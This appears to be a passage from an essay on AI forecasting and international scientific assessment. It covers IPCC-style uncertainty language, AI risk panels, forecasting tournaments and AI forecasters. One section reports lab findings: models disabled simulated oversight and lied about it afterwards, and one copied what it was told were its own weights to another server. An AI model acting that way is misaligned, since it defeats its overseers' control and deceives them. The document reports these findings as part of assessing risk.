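IPCC authors must also use an agreed vocabulary. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out as two separate scales. "Confidence" has five levels, from very low to very high, and is not a probability but a rating of how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The "likelihood" terms stand for probabilities: "likely" means 66–100%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Authors may base a likelihood on expert judgement as well as on models, so the IPCC does not object in principle to numbers based on judgement. But when scientists understand the underlying processes poorly, authors should describe only the evidence and the agreement, without giving a likelihood or a confidence level. They also may not write "about as likely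 as not" when they mean that nobody knows. Lohn's proposal for AI is meant to keep the same distinction, using numbers.

A forecasting panel such as LEAP collects a numerical forecast from each member, and its organisers can score every one. An IPCC finding is a collective judgement, and its wording is too loose to score precisely. If a report calls an event "likely" and it doesn't happen, the Brier score could be anything from 0.44, if "likely" meant 66%, to 1, if it meant certainty. The terms can also hide disagreement. The XPT's median figures for extinction from AI, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, would both count as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, because that term's range includes the range for "exceptionally unlikely". But each IPCC finding comes with what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, an explanation of the evidence and agreement behind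 it.

### An IPCC for AI

Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) that politicians could not regulate AI sensibly until they understood what it was and how fast it was developing. They proposed an international panel to tell politicians which models existed, what those models could do and where they might be in three years. The panel would leave research and policy proposals to others, which they thought would protect it from conflicts of interest. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. One of those colleagues was Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, so both he and Suleyman were running companies that the impartial panel they wanted would assess.

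The proposal departs from the IPCC in two ways. Computer scientists would run the panel with as little political involvement as possible, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries, which is partly why the summaries carry weight with them. The panel would also estimate timelines for technological milestones, so Suleyman and Schmidt were asking for forecasts too, though they did not say how to elicit or score them. Some opponents objected to using the IPCC as a model. In *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed to wide criticism of the IPCC's reports.

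After a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could do everything such an assessment requires. Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped to write, but their involvement slows it down and exposes it to bargaining. A report that covers every country's concerns also loses focus. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The United Nations would produce a broad one every few years, with states closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists outside the UN would write an annual one on the risks of the most advanced systems.

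### The report that began at Bletchley Park

The annual report already existed in an early form, which grew out of the AI safety summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. To prepare for the summit, the UK's Government Office for Science worked with outside experts to describe five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints and one in which highly capable systems behave unpredictably. The office presented these as plausible futures to plan for and did not assign them probabilities. At the summit, the UK, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a regular assessment of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal.

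The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, after an interim version in May 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but cannot block anything. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. Kapoor and Narayanan, both critics of extinction odds, took part, Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

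The most obvious difficulty in copying the IPCC is speed. Pouget and colleagues say a full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which the length of software task that AI agents could complete 80% of the time doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the length more than triples in a year and grows between 380-fold and 4,000-fold over an IPCC cycle. The leaders of the International AI Safety Report found even annual publication too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced the first of two shorter updates in October 2025. The second full report covered evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish tasks that take a person about half an hour. It projected that agents could complete tasks lasting days by 2030 if the trend continued. By December 2026, agents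 were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Companies also hold much of the best evidence. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that companies would come to expect to report to a body they trusted, and that if some refused, the panel could at least gather everything already public. Pouget and colleagues noted that the interim report had no way of using confidential data. They suggested trusted intermediaries, which would collect companies' test results and remove sensitive details before passing them on. Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 report, but commenting on a draft does not give the panel access to company data. Bengio and colleagues still list companies' incentive to keep important information private among the obstacles to managing risk. Forecasting panels have the same problem to a slightly smaller degree, because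 an industry employee on LEAP can use private knowledge in her forecast without revealing it.

### What the report does with disagreement

A panel assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems has less evidence to draw on than climate scientists, who have a long record of measurements and a large peer-reviewed literature. Research on loss of control is thin, and some of the important work never goes through peer review. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that expert opinion could offer some guidance where research was lacking but "cannot replace research". The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

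That summary is accurate but of little use to a minister, because it omits how many experts hold each view and what they mean by "modest", both of which a forecasting survey would show. It does, however, avoid presenting a median as a consensus.

The 2026 edition is more useful because it breaks the risk into parts. Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of control would require three things: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to use that ability, and people deploying them where they could do harm. They then review the evidence on each. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal at all costs disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it afterwards. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But models could not reliably pass the identity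 checks needed to rent computing power. This evidence bears on the question about self-copying models that FRI's adversarial collaboration had ranked among its best. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the likelihood and timing of a loss of control remain uncertain, and they give no probability for it.

Elsewhere the 2026 report does contain probabilities. For the first time its authors used forecasts from FRI, along with scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states. The OECD describes four paths for AI up to 2030 and pairs each with a precedent:

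| Path to 2030 | What AI is like in 2030 | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Fast at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and in need of close support | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years |
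| Progress accelerates | A match for people, or better, at mental work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and do not rank them, much like the UK's 2023 scenarios, so an official must guess whether to prepare equally for each. FRI's forecasts provide some of the missing guidance. The report cites an FRI pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In another FRI survey, experts expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

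Bengio and colleagues thus give numbers for capabilities and their near-term effects but not for catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar division, although Bengio and colleagues do not defend it as a principle. It leaves out the figures that forecasters disagree about most, which would also matter most in deciding whether to halt or restrict AI development.

The report's influence is easiest to trace in research planning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda for technical research, quotes the first full edition's account of the disagreement over loss of control and treats that disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk. Effects on law are harder to find, partly because the report is neutral and makes no recommendations that a legislature could adopt. Published criticism has concerned both the report's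 balance and its method. Ireland's representative on the interim report's advisory panel recorded a dissent, saying the tone was too negative. Pouget and colleagues also objected that the report covered risks but not benefits, and that most of the few dozen countries involved were rich.

### Letting states into the room

Wider participation brings the risk that states will weaken the findings. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes Finland trying to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change in a recent IPCC summary. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear. In response to such worries, the IPCC (2024) says that its authors take part in the approval session and make sure that any change is scientifically sound and consistent with the full report. This should keep false statements out of the summary, but it does much less to stop states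 from blocking true ones.

Pouget and colleagues accepted some dilution of the conclusions so that states would treat them as their own, and proposed the separate scientists' report so that there would also be a frank version. They also considered a compromise, modelled on the UN committee that studies atomic radiation, in which governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. They thought this model suited AI poorly, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions about the technology's economic benefits.

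The UN has nonetheless chosen a body closer to a scientists' panel than to the IPCC. The General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. According to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre, the panel must report every year and has 40 members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international bodies. The Secretary-General proposed the members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

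Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, describes the founding resolution as the work of all 193 member states, but that agreement had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and opposed the panel's creation, arguing that it overstepped the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Another 72 members cast no vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called for a vote. The Group of 77 wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping the rules for AI. The opposition of the country with the leading AI companies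 is a serious handicap for a body whose main advantage was supposed to be universal acceptance.

The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 safety report, where governments may entrench useless rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. The two bodies are not fully independent, which weakens the support their agreement provides, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He said on the preliminary report's release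 that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. If a panel waits for good evidence, it will have the least to offer on the risks that develop fastest.

### A panel that can set off an investigation

The European Union has partly addressed this problem by connecting a panel to a regulator. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The experts can send the office a "qualified alert", setting out the facts and their reasons, if they have grounds to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or if they think it meets the Act's conditions for being treated as a systemic risk.

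An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers but does not oblige it to act. The Commission can demand documents from the company and evaluate the model, and if the risk proves serious, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The experts need grounds for suspicion but don't have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and an investigation can then obtain the company data that the international panels lack. The procedure also partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that the state justify its restrictions, because a company facing one can dispute stated facts about its own model. It helps less with dangers that no existing model presents, because the experts would have no concrete risk to report.

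## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that superforecasters had given the results AI systems later achieved on these benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups did worst on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned.

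The experts' more accurate forecasts on AI may not show that they understood it better than the superforecasters did. The same advances in language models raised scores on several benchmarks at once, so the four misses are not independent. Experts also made larger errors than superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters in both fields, but it happened only in AI.

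The two groups tied over all 38 questions. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both groups far outscored a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat a formula that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat the trend formula.

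### Other contests before and since

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before the XPT. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays prizes for accuracy. They covered MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU by June 2022. The best scores were about 50% and 68%. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* later used the same forecasts to check whether expectations had exceeded actual progress. The forecasters may have misjudged how much companies would spend on AI rather than how much progress each dollar would buy.

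The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, had more mixed results. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had resolved clearly and found no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, only narrowly better than chance, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across Metaculus. Prieto doubted that some of the measures were very informative about AI. One tracked the world's largest supercomputers, several of which lacked the chips AI developers use.

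Forecasters did better in a survey that AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, ran for 2025. Most of its 421 participants had answered a call on social media or in a newsletter, and half of all participants expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
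|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

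These forecasts looked only a year ahead, and some participants knew that a new OpenAI model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. Even this unusually bullish group expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. OpenAI also raised its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which the group had given only a 30% chance.

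Biology experts had made a similar mistake in a study that FRI published in July 2025. FRI asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most experts didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. Tests by FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio then found that an existing OpenAI model already had. By the experts' own conditional forecasts, their median estimate should have been 1.5%.

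### A prize problem in mathematics

LEAP provides a more recent test. In August and September 2025 its panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved one in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years.

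In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 therefore can't count before September 2028, and "by 2027" should resolve as false. The 10% forecast will then probably earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the question had asked only whether AI would find a solution by then, the same forecast would have scored 0.81.

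Mayland had noticed the rule and gave a probability of 2% for 2027. But he gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, largely because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although a rival company found a solution first.

The waiting period also explains some of the panel's low figures for 2030, since the Clay Institute took over seven years to award its only prize so far. It doesn't explain why some panellists wrote that AI lacked the creativity for such problems, or why more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites that survey and admits that his own forecast was a 7% chance by December 2027.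 In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, but for a harder test that required AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof.

Todd is a member of the LEAP panel and reviewed several of its other forecasts. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most panellists gave, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

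### Task lengths and dates for AGI

METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

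The panel's medians match the older trend almost exactly. With a little over eight months left and task lengths doubling every seven months, the trend implied 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours. Progress then sped up. It also outpaced a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted that by December models would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. By early March she had decided that this was much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to test the best models.

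Forecasters may be underestimating AI's test scores more than its usefulness. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's systems handled in practice and 41 times as long as those Google's handled. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and a forecaster who expected slow progress on real work would look more accurate than one graded on METR's tasks. The companies' revenue is harder to reconcile with this view, because customers are paying for more than forecasters expected.

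The disagreement is widest over artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

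The AI Futures Project expects something at least as impressive within about a year. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all its authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The gap between this forecast and LEAP's is partly due to LEAP's cost limit and its requirement that a majority of panellists agree. LEAP's experts also answered in the spring, before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. But the AI Futures Project's standard of top experts is higher than LEAP's 90th percentile, so the definitions can't explain a gap of two decades.

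The project's own forecasts have erred in the opposite direction. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own group's work and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. So far AI has advanced more slowly than in the scenario but faster than most panels expected.

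### From next year to 2100

FRI tested whether the more accurate short-run forecasters in the XPT also tended to agree about long-run risk, which would give a minister some reason to trust them about the year 2100. It divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This may partly be because the 38 questions were a noisy measure of skill, and a noisy measure correlates weakly with anything. But the result was similar in the AI Digest survey, where people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as people who expected them later.

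Tetlock's research gives reason for caution about long-range forecasts in general. In the political forecasts he collected from the 1980s onwards, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. A 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster over time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage in the short run. That pattern is mildly encouraging for AI experts, who did have an advantage on the XPT's benchmarks. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI.

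Faster progress should also affect superforecasters' views of the danger. In the XPT, they more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction by AI before 2100 when told to assume that AGI, or something as transformative, arrived by 2070. Four times their median of 0.38% is about 1.5%, half the AI experts' 3%. Correcting their timelines would therefore close part of the gap, and the rest must come from different beliefs about what advanced AI would do.

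The XPT's low estimates were awkward for effective altruists and for rationalists, an overlapping online community that has long worried about AI. Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, treated them in 2023 as a serious reason to lower his estimate of the risk. Others discounted them, arguing that most superforecasters knew little about AI and had mistaken the progress of 2022 for hype, and that rewarding people for guessing each other's answers could not make up for that. Some preferred Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, 13 of whom had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The XPT superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe was about 2%, but the two questions differed, and Samotsvety's sample was small.

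The benchmark results support discounting superforecasters on AI capabilities, but give less support for doing so on politics. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking two AI forecasting systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI down, a cause his movement has invested in heavily. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided the question was too unusual for them, and pointed out that AI experts, including rationalists, had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. He also admitted that rejecting the first forecast that conflicted with his worldview looked bad.

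*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives a reason to take that admission seriously. It examines *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and then become agents. Most of its political and cultural predictions, such as a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, did not. *AI 2027* repeated the pattern, wrongly predicting that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Nardo argues that this is because people can forecast capabilities by extending a line on a graph, but have no such line for how voters will react to an accident or whether two governments will negotiate. The sample is only two scenarios with an author in common, but political reactions are what a ministry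 would most need help forecasting.

### AI systems as forecasters

Officials may soon consult AI systems instead of expert panels. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. ForecastBench, FRI's own test, combines questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, but the difference was well within chance.

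Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objected that the humans had stopped competing. Its *Not So Fast* points out that FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on a statistical adjustment since. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. In an earlier FRI test, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. FRI acknowledged that its baseline was ageing and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

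Metaculus gives professionals and bots the same live questions, which avoids the problem of an ageing baseline. In mid-2025 a team of its professionals led the ten best bots by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) later put the lead at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Bots have also risen in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. An AI system came third in the spring of 2026, and in July Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer round. By 20 August a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, considers such contests closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

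Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and none of this evidence contradicts them yet. AI's parity with people on ordinary questions has not corrected the errors in forecasts about AI itself. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the best human and AI forecasters had both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI published its solution to one within months.
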